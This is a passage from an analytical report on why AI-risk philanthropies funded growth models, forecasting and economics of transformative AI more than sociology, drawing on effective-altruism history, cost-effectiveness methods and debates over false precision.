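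An economist who accepts this assumption doesn't need to predict when such AI will arrive, which makes the work easier to do well. Economists are better at predicting how a labor market will respond to a new kind of worker than when engineers will build one. The sixteen papers covered much more than growth. Pascual Restrepo modeled an economy in which wages end up close to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labor's share of income approaches zero. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimated that 7.2 million American workers, many of them in clerical jobs, are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton showed that a country that imports AI from a few powerful companies can end up worse off, even if the AI makes its firms more productive.

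Some of the papers came close to political economy. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig considered the old argument that central planning fails because no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. If AI could gather and process that knowledge, central planning might outperform markets, and much would depend on who controlled the AI. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet modeled what happens if AI passes on information almost perfectly. The people who produce the information earn less from it, so they may produce less, until AI has little reliable new information to pass on.

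But the assumption also leaves out several questions that matter to a donor worried about catastrophe. It specifies how capable the systems are, but not whether they do what people want. Because it treats the technology as already built, the authors did not need to explain which companies built it, what pressures those companies were under, or whether governments could have changed the outcome. A sociologist of technology would probably start with those questions. The assumption also leaves out the years before the "country of geniuses" exists, unless an author chooses to model them, as Ben Jones did in part by showing that experiments and regulatory approval would still slow innovation.

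The white paper's proposed methods have similar limits. It called for work with other disciplines and included questions about concentrated power, but the methods it discussed were theoretical models, new economic indicators, measures of welfare, assessments of tasks and simulations with AI agents. These did not include interviewing the staff of an AI company or observing a regulator at work, though researchers who use such methods would find the questions relevant. NBER rules also kept policy recommendations out of the conference volume, so a donor could use it to think about taxes or safety spending in an AI economy, but not for advice on which policies to support.

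### Whether AI risk donors created, seeded or followed the field

The economics of AI is older than nearly all of the grants above. The NBER held its first conference on the subject in 2017, before the Global Priorities Institute opened, and published the papers in 2019. They included one on AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones, and one on AI and inequality by Korinek and Stiglitz. Korinek was already working on AI when the course grant arrived in 2021.

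This older network also had different funders. According to the 2025 volume's editors, the economist Shane Greenstein founded the NBER's initiative on digital economics and AI with support from the Sloan Foundation, a New York philanthropy that funds science and economics. Sloan and Microsoft now support the initiative, and the NBER also lists them as supporters of the 2025 conference. The senior economists who wrote for the volume had university posts and long careers before AI risk donors took an interest in the subject, so those donors' few hundred thousand dollars probably did not create a field that includes Athey and Stiglitz.

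The donors' influence is easier to see in the ideas and a few careers. Economists at the 2017 conference mostly discussed AI that did particular tasks well. Open Philanthropy had been writing about transformative AI since 2016, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adopted its definition in 2024. Halperin went from a Forethought fellowship in 2022 to the white paper in 2024 and the Virginia center in 2025. Trammell, a long-standing affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, also helped with the white paper. Halperin might have taken up AI anyway, since ChatGPT made the subject much more popular with economists after 2022. Still, the donors supported work on transformative AI when few economics departments took it seriously, and small grants can matter more at that stage.

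The donors are best described as having seeded the study of transformative AI. In the wider economics of AI, they followed Sloan and the NBER. Their influence over how the subject is framed may already be fading. In 2024 the leading definition came from a donor, but the scenario that economists worked from in September 2025 came from the head of an AI company.

The other funders' choices also make it harder to attribute the preference for economics to effective altruism or fear of human extinction. Sloan's support for the NBER is weak evidence, because the NBER is an organization of economists. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is a better comparison. It funds quantitative studies of AI at work, a subject that anthropologists and sociologists also study by watching and interviewing workers. Its concerns are quite different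 from those of AI risk donors, who had mostly left this question about today's jobs to others, but it also chose quantitative research.

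## The view that growth models and forecasts answer a donor's questions best

Donors can justify paying for growth models and forecasts by the decisions they have to make, especially how much to give to AI and how soon. Open Philanthropy's staff had published this argument by June 2021, a few months before the first of its large forecasting grants, so they did not invent it afterward to defend those grants.

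### The size and timing of AI's effects

Davidson (2021) explained in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that Open Philanthropy wanted the research to show how large AI's impact on society would be and when it would come. Davidson wrote that the case for working on AI's risks is stronger "the larger the impact, and the sooner the impact will be felt." Open Philanthropy could use the answer to weigh AI against its other causes and to set priorities within its AI work.

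Growth theory helps answer how large AI's effects could be. Davidson estimated that at 30% growth a year, a decade would bring as much economic and technological progress as the past century. Growth theory also served as a check on a forecast of when such AI might arrive. Cotra's draft report put the chance of AI that pushes world growth to about 20–30% a year at roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Those probabilities would have been far too high if economists had good reason to expect 3% growth until 2100. Davidson concluded that they had no such reason, partly because standard growth models often predict explosive growth once a modeler assumes that AI can replace human workers.

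Davidson then multiplied two rough lower bounds:

*chance of human-level AI in time (over 30%) × chance of explosive growth given such AI (over 1/3) = at least 10%*

Human-level AI here means systems that could replace people in most jobs, including scientific research and starting businesses. "In time" means early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100. The first factor rests mainly on research on compute and the history of technology, and the second on growth models and economic history.

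The result depends heavily on the first factor. Davidson's other report had put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at about 20%, which would lower the product to about 7%. Cotra's 80% would raise it to about 27%, although the two reports define human-level AI slightly differently. Davidson's own central estimate for explosive growth was about 25%, but Davidson warned that it was not stable. The central estimate for stagnation, in which the world economy would take about 50 years to double, was around 40%.

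A donor choosing between causes may not need to know whether the chance is 7% or 27%, since either is high for an event of this size. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, relied on a similarly rough number, the organization's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He made AI risk Open Philanthropy's largest commitment of the year, mainly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He wrote that if the chance had been negligible, AI risk would still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority.

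The 20-year estimate also changed what seemed worth funding. Karnofsky had once thought that current safety research would be useless by the time AI became transformative, because AI methods would have changed so much. That argument was weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years.

Differences in growth forecasts may also explain why people disagree about policy. Cotra told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that people who worry about extinction expect AI to overturn society within perhaps five years, or even a week, and want to stretch the change to about ten years. She said people who want faster progress expect the benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and hope to cut that to 35. The host, Rob Wiblin, said forecasts of AI's effect ranged from an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to growth of more than 1,000% a year, and he thought people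 at either end would probably change what they work on if they adopted the opposite view.

### How Coefficient Giving compares causes

Growth models and forecasts became inputs to a method that Open Philanthropy already used for choosing causes. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* sets out its three criteria:

- importance, meaning how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply;
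- neglectedness, meaning how little money and attention the problem gets from others;
- tractability, meaning whether more philanthropic money could bring significant progress.

Lead poisoning does well on all three. It causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year, but philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it before Coefficient Giving launched a dedicated fund in 2024. Malaria and tuberculosis, with similar health burdens, attracted a hundred times more. Progress also seemed possible, since blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric.

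For AI, growth models and forecasts mostly help a donor judge importance and reveal little about tractability. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to judge a few years ahead. That shift probably made growth models more attractive and weakened the case for studying how regulators and companies would respond.

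### Rough calculations

Once Coefficient Giving has chosen a cause, its staff often estimate how much good a grant would do per dollar. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the basic formula:

*return = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success ÷ cost*

The formula's common unit is the benefit of giving $1 to a person who earns $50,000 a year. Poorer people gain more from each dollar, so Hickman values a rise in income at $50,000 × ln(new income ÷ old income). Doubling anyone's income for a year is therefore worth about 35,000 units. Staff value a year of healthy life as highly as three years of doubled income, or roughly 100,000 units. They usually look for a return of at least 2,000 units per dollar, or one healthy year for every $50.

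Open Philanthropy's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) includes an estimate for a trial of a cholesterol drug as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff expected 3.3 million patients to take the drug if it worked, and expected it to cut their risk of death by 0.6 percentage points. That would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year, worth $54 billion in the common unit. They assumed the grant would bring the treatment forward by one year, gave the trials a 40% chance of success and put the full cost of the program at $7 million, for a return of about 3,000 units per dollar.

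More than a year later, Open Philanthropy thought the chance of success should have been closer to 30% and the speed-up closer to three years. Those two changes alone would more than double the return, though a longer wait for widespread use would offset some of that gain. The speed-up affected the estimate most, and staff revised it partly because the researcher had few other sources of funding, so even for a medical trial the result depended heavily on a judgment about what other people would have done.

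These methods are most developed for health and income. In early 2021 Cotra was trying to develop an equivalent for AI risk by estimating how much existential risk the last dollar spent on improving the long-run future would remove. Such an estimate could serve the same purpose for AI as the 2,000-unit minimum does for health. Making it requires some view of when the danger will come and how large it will be.

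### What a study is worth to a donor

Research of this kind is useful to a grantmaker only if the answer could change where money goes. Economists use the term "value of information" for the gain from knowing the answer before deciding. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A donor has divided most of its budget between malaria nets and AI risk, and has $10 million left. Nets do 10 units of good per million dollars. AI risk work does 25 units per million if explosive growth is coming and 2 units if it isn't. The donor puts the chance of explosive growth at 30%, so AI risk work does an expected 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 2 = 8.9 units per million. Nets do better, so without more information the donor spends the whole $10 million on them and does 100 units of good.

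Suppose a study could settle whether explosive growth is coming. There is a 30% chance that it would find that it is, and the donor would then move the money to AI risk. Otherwise the money would stay with nets. On average, each million would do 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10 = 14.5 units of good. The donor would need only $6.9 million to do 100 units, instead of $10 million, so it could pay up to $3.1 million for the study without being worse off.

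| Invented study | Average good per $1 million afterward | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth study that is always right | 14.5 units | $3.1 million |
| Growth study that is right 80% of the time | 12.5 units | $2.0 million |
| Growth study that is right 55% of the time | 10 units | nothing |
| Study of AI companies that is always right | 13.2 units | $2.4 million |

The study that is right 55% of the time is worthless to the donor because it can't change the decision. Even if it predicted explosive growth, the estimate for AI risk work would rise only to 9.9 units per million, and the donor would still choose nets.

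The last row assumes that the 25 units are an average of two equally likely cases. In a world of explosive growth, AI risk work does 50 units per million if AI companies use its results, and none if they ignore them. Learning which case is true is worth nearly as much as a perfect growth study, and an organizational sociologist may be better able to investigate it than an economist. The value of information is a good reason to pay for research before making large grants. It favors growth models over other social science only if growth models are more likely to change the split, or cost less for the same effect.

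The example also shows why a large donor might spend heavily on research. If the same returns held for $1 billion, about what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026, the study that is right 80% of the time would be worth about $200 million, more than twice the $89 million for forecasting and compute trends. But returns normally fall as a donor spends more. Tereick (2024) similarly argued in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* that forecasting had taken about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending, so it did not have to become a huge industry to justify the cost.

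Tereick, who led the forecasting program, added that Open Philanthropy had made its past forecasting grants partly to inform its own decisions. Several commenters doubted that the grants had done so. One, the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, compared forecasting to a card game that effective altruists enjoy.

### Assumptions, scores and common units

Supporters of quantitative work also value it because it exposes assumptions to criticism. A critic of Davidson can accept the 30% and dispute the one-third, and readers can see how the conclusion changes. Open Philanthropy's estimate for a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint gives a plausible range for most inputs, so readers can test how much the result depends on them. They couldn't do that with a grant report that only called the scanner "promising". Staff found that the grant still beat their minimum when they set any single input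 to the pessimistic end of its range. But if five of the inputs are pessimistic together (the chance that the method is validated, the share of countries that adopt it, the effects on licensed and unlicensed paint makers, and the credit due to the scanner's development), the return falls from about 6,500 to about 650 units per dollar, well below the minimum.

Critics can only challenge the assumptions they can see, though, and a model may leave out the one that matters most. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* lists such omissions among the limits of its method. Stating assumptions openly doesn't always produce agreement either. The people in Wiblin's thousandfold dispute over growth had explained their reasons to one another at length and still disagreed. Cotra thought that one side gave most weight to a century of steady 2% growth and the other to the acceleration over the past 10,000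 years. Another growth model might not change either side's view, in which case it would have no value to a donor.

Forecasts can also be scored, which matters to a funder that often can't tell what its grants achieved. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, quotes an internal document by Muehlhauser on why Open Philanthropy's staff attach probabilities to grant outcomes. Checking past predictions may improve later ones. A number is also clearer to colleagues than "seems likely", which could mean 55% or 90%, and a written prediction lets staff compare a grantee's progress with what they expected at the start. Staff might never learn whether their grant caused a success, but they can check whether the outcomes they predicted happened about as often as they expected.

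By March 2022 Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions, and 743 had come due and been scored. Their average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. Events happened about as often as staff had predicted, except those given a probability above 90%. Only slightly more than half of those happened, but there were just eight of them. Prieto warned that grantmakers usually scored their own predictions and had spent seconds or minutes making most of them. According to Hickman, a later review of about 1,000 predictions showed that events staff had given a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time.

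The forecasts that matter most to the case for AI risk are much harder to score. Only 13% of the staff predictions looked four years ahead or more, while Cotra's and Davidson's run to 2100. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record among old forecasts of ten years or more and found little to learn from, partly because they were often too vague to judge. To have forecasts it could score sooner, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about nearer-term AI progress in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that 69 of them had answers by June 2023. Good scores on those would still be weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

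Finally, common units let a donor compare very different causes. If one program has more strong grants than it can fund and another is struggling to find any, Coefficient Giving can move money between them until the last dollar does about as much good in each. Without a shared scale, the program with the most persuasive director might get the money instead.

But Coefficient Giving does not use this scale for everything it funds. Its farm animal welfare team uses a separate minimum, with its own assumptions about how much a chicken can suffer. To handle broader moral disagreements, the funder divides its money among several worldviews instead of ranking every grant on one scale. The choice between health and AI, where a common unit would help most, therefore still depends partly on a value judgment that growth models and forecasts can't provide.

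### Questions that already come with numbers

These advantages apply only to questions that someone has already put into numbers, which is the most serious objection to using growth models and forecasts to choose research. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that models can overvalue what is easy to measure and undervalue things like basic research and policy change. Its staff try to correct for this by also considering a grantee's leadership and the advice of experts. This can lead them to fund a good grant despite a low estimate, but it is less likely to help a research question that nobody has proposed to study, because there is no grant to consider.

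In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger compared a donor's existing programs to the streetlight in the old joke about someone who looks for lost keys only where there is light. Berger was warning donors who never compare causes, but a favored research method can narrow the search in the same way. Prieto suspected a similar problem among Open Philanthropy's own forecasters. Their longer-range predictions were as accurate as their short-range ones, possibly because they avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

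The defenders' best reply is that the three criteria gave them reasons to leave some social questions to others. In 2016 Karnofsky considered the risk that automation would worsen inequality and leave many people with worse jobs. He ranked it below misuse and accidents because he thought it would probably develop gradually and do less extreme damage, and because more people were already working on it. Labor economists could support the last of those reasons. The first is harder to defend without political economy. Karnofsky expected gradual change to leave opportunities to respond, but whether governments would take them depends on who gains from automation and how much influence they have.

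## The view that donors followed their training and funded whoever applied

Donors could have made the same grants without working out which research would serve them best. They may have kept to methods they learned while giving to the world's poor, or sociologists and anthropologists may rarely have applied for grants. Either explanation could be true whether or not growth models and forecasts are useful.

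### From GiveWell to a common unit

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, grew out of the spare-time research of eight friends who worked in finance and wanted to know where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they asked private foundations for help, but the foundations refused to share their findings. In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their hedge fund jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and turned the research into an organization. They imagined a market that rewarded charities for helping people and not just for their marketing. GiveWell then incubated Open Philanthropy, the largest AI risk donor, which became a separate entity in June 2017. Open Philanthropy got its early leader and many of its methods from GiveWell.

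Philosophers at Oxford reached similar ideas by another route. Toby Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 with Bernadette Young, then a physician in training. Its members promise to give at least 10% of their lifetime income to charity. It names the philosopher Peter Singer and two development economists, Rachel Glennerster and Michael Kremer, among its prominent early members. The economists joined in November 2009, according to *A powerful community of effective givers*, which places them twelfth on its membership list.

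Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, argued that a donor who ignores cost-effectiveness can lose nearly all the good a health budget could do. Training a guide dog and its owner in the United States costs about $40,000. Surgery for trachoma, an eye infection that causes blindness, costs less than $20 per person cured in Africa, so the same money could cure more than 2,000 people. To compare programs for different illnesses, Ord used the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a standard measure of harm to health:

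*DALYs lost = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × its severity)*

Deafness has a severity of about 33.3%, so someone who is deaf for the last 10 years of life and dies 5 years early loses 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs. Across 108 health programs, $1,000 prevented from 0.02 to 300 DALYs. The best program did about 15,000 times as much good as the worst and 60 times as much as the median one. Ord accepted that reasonable people could disagree about a DALY figure by a factor of two, but thought this hardly mattered when the gaps between programs were so large.

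Karnofsky showed the same tolerance for rough numbers when he made the case for working on AI in 2016.

### Deworming and the randomized trial

GiveWell and its allies also needed to know which programs worked, and development economists were testing that with randomized trials. Researchers choose at random who gets a program first, so if the groups later differ, the program is probably the cause.

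Deworming became one of the movement's most disputed examples. Edward Miguel and Kremer studied a program that gave Kenyan schoolchildren cheap drugs against intestinal worms and schistosomiasis. The program reached 75 schools and 32,565 pupils in random order, according to the review *The economic consequences of selected maternal and early childhood nutrition interventions*. School attendance rose by six percentage points. In a follow-up when the pupils were adults, those who had received more treatment worked 12% more hours and earned 20% more. Absences also fell at schools up to 6 kilometers away, probably because treated children spread fewer worms. However, *The Contribution of Community Health Education to Sustainable Control* notes that Miguel and Kremer found no improvement in test scores.

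These results mattered to donors because the treatment was cheap. *Deworming and Development* put the cost at about $0.25 per child per year and the likely gain in lifetime wages at more than $30 per person treated, a return of over 100 to 1. Even a donor who doubted that estimate could justify paying for treatment. If the donor gave it a one-in-twenty chance of being right and expected no gain otherwise, the expected gain would be 0.05 × $30 = $1.50, still several times the cost.

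In 2015 epidemiologists who reanalyzed the Kenyan data questioned the original results, and a review by Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, cast doubt on mass deworming in general. GiveWell continued to recommend two deworming charities, and Giving What We Can's *Is deworming really effective?* (2015) quotes its response. GiveWell (2016) then published notes of a conversation with four of the critics. Defenders of deworming denied that the whole case rested on one trial. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, for example, cites a separate program in Uganda, where children had higher test scores seven to eight years later.

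The two sides have since come closer on one point, the effect on children's weight. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* compares the latest Cochrane estimate, a gain of 0.11 kg with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.24, with a rival estimate of 0.13 kg and an interval from 0.03 to 0.24. The estimates are close, but only the rival interval excludes zero. A medical reviewer may reasonably conclude that the Cochrane result shows no reliable benefit, while a donor who multiplies the chance of a benefit by its size may still reasonably fund the pills.

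Donors who had accepted this reasoning about deworming could more easily accept it about AI, where the chance of success is also small and uncertain and the possible payoff is huge. Kremer, who worked on the deworming trials, had also published an early idea-based growth model in 1993, a forerunner of the models that Open Philanthropy used for AI. But this is weak evidence that the approach to AI was inherited from deworming, because Open Philanthropy's staff could easily have found the growth model without knowing about the trials.

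### The argument over institutions

Economists were among the first to object that this approach left out politics. Singer opened a debate on effective altruism in the Boston Review in July 2015, and HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* (2015) lists 11 respondents, including the economists Daron Acemoglu, known for work on how institutions shape growth, and Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics a few months later.

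Acemoglu started from research showing that economic development does the most to lift people out of poverty. If development depends on political institutions, a watchdog such as Amnesty International may do more for the poor than a health charity. But nobody can measure what a dollar to Amnesty does for a country's institutions, so donors who rank charities by measured results will tend not to fund it. Acemoglu also worried that when charities take over services such as health care, citizens have less reason to trust the state or hold it to account.

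Deaton went further, arguing that trials capture a program's immediate effects but not the setting in which it works or its unintended consequences. The World Bank and national aid agencies had the same evidence as GiveWell and far more money, yet they had not ended poverty, so Deaton concluded that the obstacle was political. He accused Rwanda's president of using better health care for mothers and children to win foreign support for an oppressive government. He told students who wanted to help that they should go to Washington or London and oppose the arms trade and trade deals that benefit only drug companies.

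Rwanda's health minister, Agnes Binagwaho, was furious at Deaton's argument, which she felt treated the country's health gains as nothing more than support for a dictatorship. In *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus* (2015), she pointed out that all Rwandans had access to health insurance and that deaths in childbirth had fallen at an unprecedented rate.

Singer replied that effective altruists were not committed to trials and would work for political reform if it had a higher expected value than bed nets. He added that people often don't know the root causes of poverty, or can't change them, and that treating the symptoms still saves lives. In 2018, 15 economists, including Deaton and Joseph Stiglitz, attacked what they called the "aid effectiveness" craze. Singer answered in The Japan Times (2018) that donors were likely to do more good by helping individuals than by trying to remove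 root causes.

Singer's reply to the critics is hard to refute, which limits what it can explain. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is There a Conflict Between Altruism and Economic Growth?* (2015) observed that supporters can answer any example of wasteful giving by saying they favor only the effective kind. The economist Eva Vivalt's *In defense of effective altruism* made a similar argument. She thought many criticisms of the movement's chosen charities were valid, but that its principles didn't require those charities. If so, the principles can't explain why donors preferred economists to sociologists, and the explanation must lie with the people who applied them.

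Later events partly support Singer's view. Open Philanthropy put large sums into AI risk and security policy, which no one could test with a randomized trial. Some effective altruists also took up Acemoglu's point about development. In 2020 Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued on the movement's online forum that research and advocacy to promote growth in poorer countries would probably do more good than programs backed by trials. They were writing about how poor countries catch up, not whether AI could speed up growth in the richest ones. Still, they responded to the limits of trial-based economics by turning to another branch of economics, the study of growth.

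AI risk donors' background explains some of their choices much better than others. They mostly didn't fund randomized trials of AI at work, as they would have if they had simply copied development economics. Other funders did, including Schmidt Sciences, which supports a study that randomizes the introduction of AI among more than 1.2 million businesses in Southeast Asia. Forecasting came to the donors largely through Tetlock's work in psychology, and compute trends through computer science. Donors seem to have carried over from global health the habit of comparing options by expected good per dollar, which favors any field with numerical results.

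### Who applied, and who had other funders

The supply explanation starts from the fact that donors can only choose among people willing to work with them. A sociologist who thinks transformative AI is a sales pitch is unlikely to ask for money to prepare for it. Some prominent critics did reject the donors' premise. When in 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, and three co-authors replied that talk of hypothetical risks drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. But Gebru is a computer scientist, and the views of a few well-known critics don't show what most sociologists or anthropologists believed.

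Social scientists who accepted the premise also found few openings. In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019), the OpenAI researchers Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked for people who could run careful experiments on how humans judge arguments made by AI systems. That work suited psychologists who could program, but not anthropologists or historians of technology.

A 2022 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how hard it is to tell a lack of applicants from a lack of interest among funders. A law researcher complained that technically trained grantmakers struggled to judge legal and political projects. A commenter answered that funders were already interested in such work, and the researcher conceded that the main problem might be a shortage of people.

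Critical social scientists also had other potential funders. In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its priorities as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. The members include Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* describes Ford and Omidyar as "tacklers of inequality" and Mellon as a supporter of the humanities. These funders start by asking who has power over AI and who is harmed by it, questions much closer to sociology and political economy than to growth theory.

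The first grants from the coalition's shared fund came in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* gives the amounts:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Civics, led by Data & Society | $3 million | Giving communities a voice in how people build and use AI, starting with events in libraries |
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government |
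| DAIR Institute | $500,000 | Research led by affected communities |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding technology companies accountable for their economic effects |
| Seven other organizations | $500,000 each | Civil rights, journalism, foreign policy, education and other work |
| Open call | $10 million | Groups working on AI and the public interest |

The foundations also make their own grants as part of the initiative. Granted AI mentions initial awards of $2 million each to AI Now and Brookings, a Washington think tank. Each would be four times as large as AI Now's grant from the shared fund.

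Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. That is less than a third of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI in 2025 and at most a tenth of what it expects to spend in 2026. Only part of the pledge will pay for research, since the coalition also supports journalists, artists and campaigners. The coalition formed in late 2025, so it can't explain why Open Philanthropy funded so little sociology between 2015 and 2023, though some of the coalition's members were supporting critical work on technology well before it formed.

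An AI risk donor could reasonably treat these foundations as a reason to spend elsewhere, but only if the foundations fund research on the questions the donor needs answered. Coefficient Giving counts neglectedness in favor of a cause, and a field with several rich funders is less neglected. Humanity AI's grantees, however, mostly study or campaign on harms to workers, students and citizens. None of the grants in the table is for a study of how an AI company's staff decide whether to release a dangerous model, so research of that kind could get no money from either group of funders.

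### Telling inheritance, supply and fit apart

Application records would be the most useful evidence for testing this view, but AI risk donors generally publish the grants they make and not the proposals they reject. If a donor received 200 proposals from economists and forecasters and 10 from sociologists, and funded one in ten from each group, it would make 20 grants to the first group and one to the second without any bias in its choices. If 100 sociologists had applied and only one had won a grant, a shortage of applicants would be a poor explanation for the gap. The records would also need to include the reasons for rejection, because the donor might have had good reasons to turn down the other 99.

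| Evidence | Donors followed their training | Few social scientists applied | The methods fit the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals from sociologists | Many, with a low success rate | Few, with an ordinary success rate | Many, rejected because the results wouldn't change a grant |
| Evaluators with different training judge the same proposals | They choose differently | They choose alike | They choose alike once they agree on the decision |
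| Later use of the finished work | Growth models and forecasts change few decisions | Little to compare | Growth models and forecasts change more decisions than other studies do |

In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Main Track passed over four groups that other evaluators supported, which comes close to the test in the second row. All four groups had applied, so a lack of applicants can't explain the disagreement. But the round doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the evaluators on the Fairness and Freedom Tracks had different instructions as well as different backgrounds.

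Donors also influence who applies. Open Philanthropy paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's early planning, which helped create an organization that could later use its forecasting grants. It could have tried the same with a few sociologists who took transformative AI seriously, but nothing in its published grants suggests that it did. A shortage of applicants may explain why sociologists were missing in the first year or two, but that explanation weakens with each year that a donor builds up some fields and leaves others alone.

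Coefficient Giving now relies less on whoever applies. According to the updated notice for its AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, staff will spend more of their time finding and filling gaps. If its grants still include no sociology in a few years, a lack of applicants will be a much less convincing explanation.

### Development economics and AI meet again

In its June 2026 call, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving brings together its work on global health and AI. It acknowledges that global health philanthropy has historically assumed the future will be much like the past, and asks what donors should do if that is wrong. In one scenario, AI drives explosive growth and ending poverty becomes technically possible, but depends on political support for sharing the gains. In another, AI takes over call center and software work, and countries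 that hoped to grow rich by exporting these services lose their route out of poverty.

Many of the suggested projects go well beyond growth models. One would study how governments with weak tax offices could replace revenue from wages, with case studies in three or four countries. Another would place a small team inside a government to redesign cash transfers, and a third would work out the governance, law and political economy of a global institution to share AI's benefits with the poor. A training program for doctoral students lists economics, public health and political science. The call doesn't mention sociology or anthropology, but anyone can apply, including people who have never worked on AI.

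Coefficient Giving still shows GiveWell's influence, writing that the core questions remain who benefits, by how much, at what cost and compared to what. It is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact, such as informing a particular official's decision. That rule could exclude an open-ended ethnography as effectively as a list of approved disciplines would. However, Mousa, the program officer who announced the call, told applicants that they didn't need to quantify their impact themselves (Mousa 2026). The call also leaves extinction-level risks to another fund, so even a strong response from social scientists would be weak evidence of how they would fare in applying for the donors' main AI funding.

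J-PAL, a network of economists based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has applied randomized trials directly to AI. Its researchers have led more than 2,500 evaluations of social programs since 2003, and it started Project AI Evidence in 2025. None of the project's named backers is an AI risk donor. MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations* lists the funders as Google.org, Community Jameel, the Canadian and British governments, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt, with Amazon Web Services as a partner.

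The first round supported four randomized trials and four pilots in seven countries, according to J-PAL's *Leading on AI for Social Good*. In Tamil Nadu, health workers will use a handheld device and a prediction model to look for people who may have had a heart attack without knowing it. A pilot in India and Kenya will explore whether teachers use AI-generated advice on what their pupils need. One of its researchers is Acemoglu, who expects AI to have much smaller economic effects than the explosive growth models imply. In 2015 he criticized trials as a guide to where donors should give, but he evidently still finds them useful for testing a classroom tool.

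These grants are small. J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence* (2025), the call for the second round, offers up to $200,000 for a full trial and $75,000 for a pilot, so four of each would cost at most $1.1 million. The research agenda includes some questions that sociologists also study, such as how AI tools change relations between managers and employees. J-PAL reports more than 100 expressions of interest, compared with the eight projects it first supported. But in the second round it accepted proposals only from researchers within its network or with close ties to it, and paid only for randomized trials and preparatory work. The response is therefore good evidence that development economists want to study AI, but it doesn't show how many sociologists would apply if a funder asked them.

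## The view that these numbers claim more than the evidence allows

Critics accuse AI risk donors of false precision, which means stating a number more exactly or confidently than the evidence allows. A growth rate or a date may be what a donor needs and still be little better than a guess. Some critics think nobody can attach a meaningful probability to an event like the arrival of transformative AI. Others, who have the stronger case, accept such estimates in principle but object to how particular forecasters made them.

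### Risk, uncertainty and events without precedent

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the probabilities, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. One of Knight's examples was a champagne maker, who can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and so can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, no such record exists.

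Later theorists, notably Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, defined probability as a person's degree of belief, as shown by the bets that person would accept. By that definition, anyone can have a probability for anything, including an event that has never happened before. But a 50% based on ignorance differs from one based on knowledge. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color they need to draw, although they have no reason to think either color is more likely in the second.

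A forecaster predicting a first-ever event has to use evidence from other events, and the choice of events can determine the forecast. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for things that haven't happened yet, illustrates this. After *n* years without the event, the rule gives a chance of *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) that it will happen in the next *m* years. The table applies the rule to transformative AI over the ten years from 2026.

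| Start of the count | Years without transformative AI | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| First farming, about 10,000 years ago | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Dartmouth workshop that named the field of AI, 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| Transformer, the design behind today's language models, 2017 | 9 | 50% |

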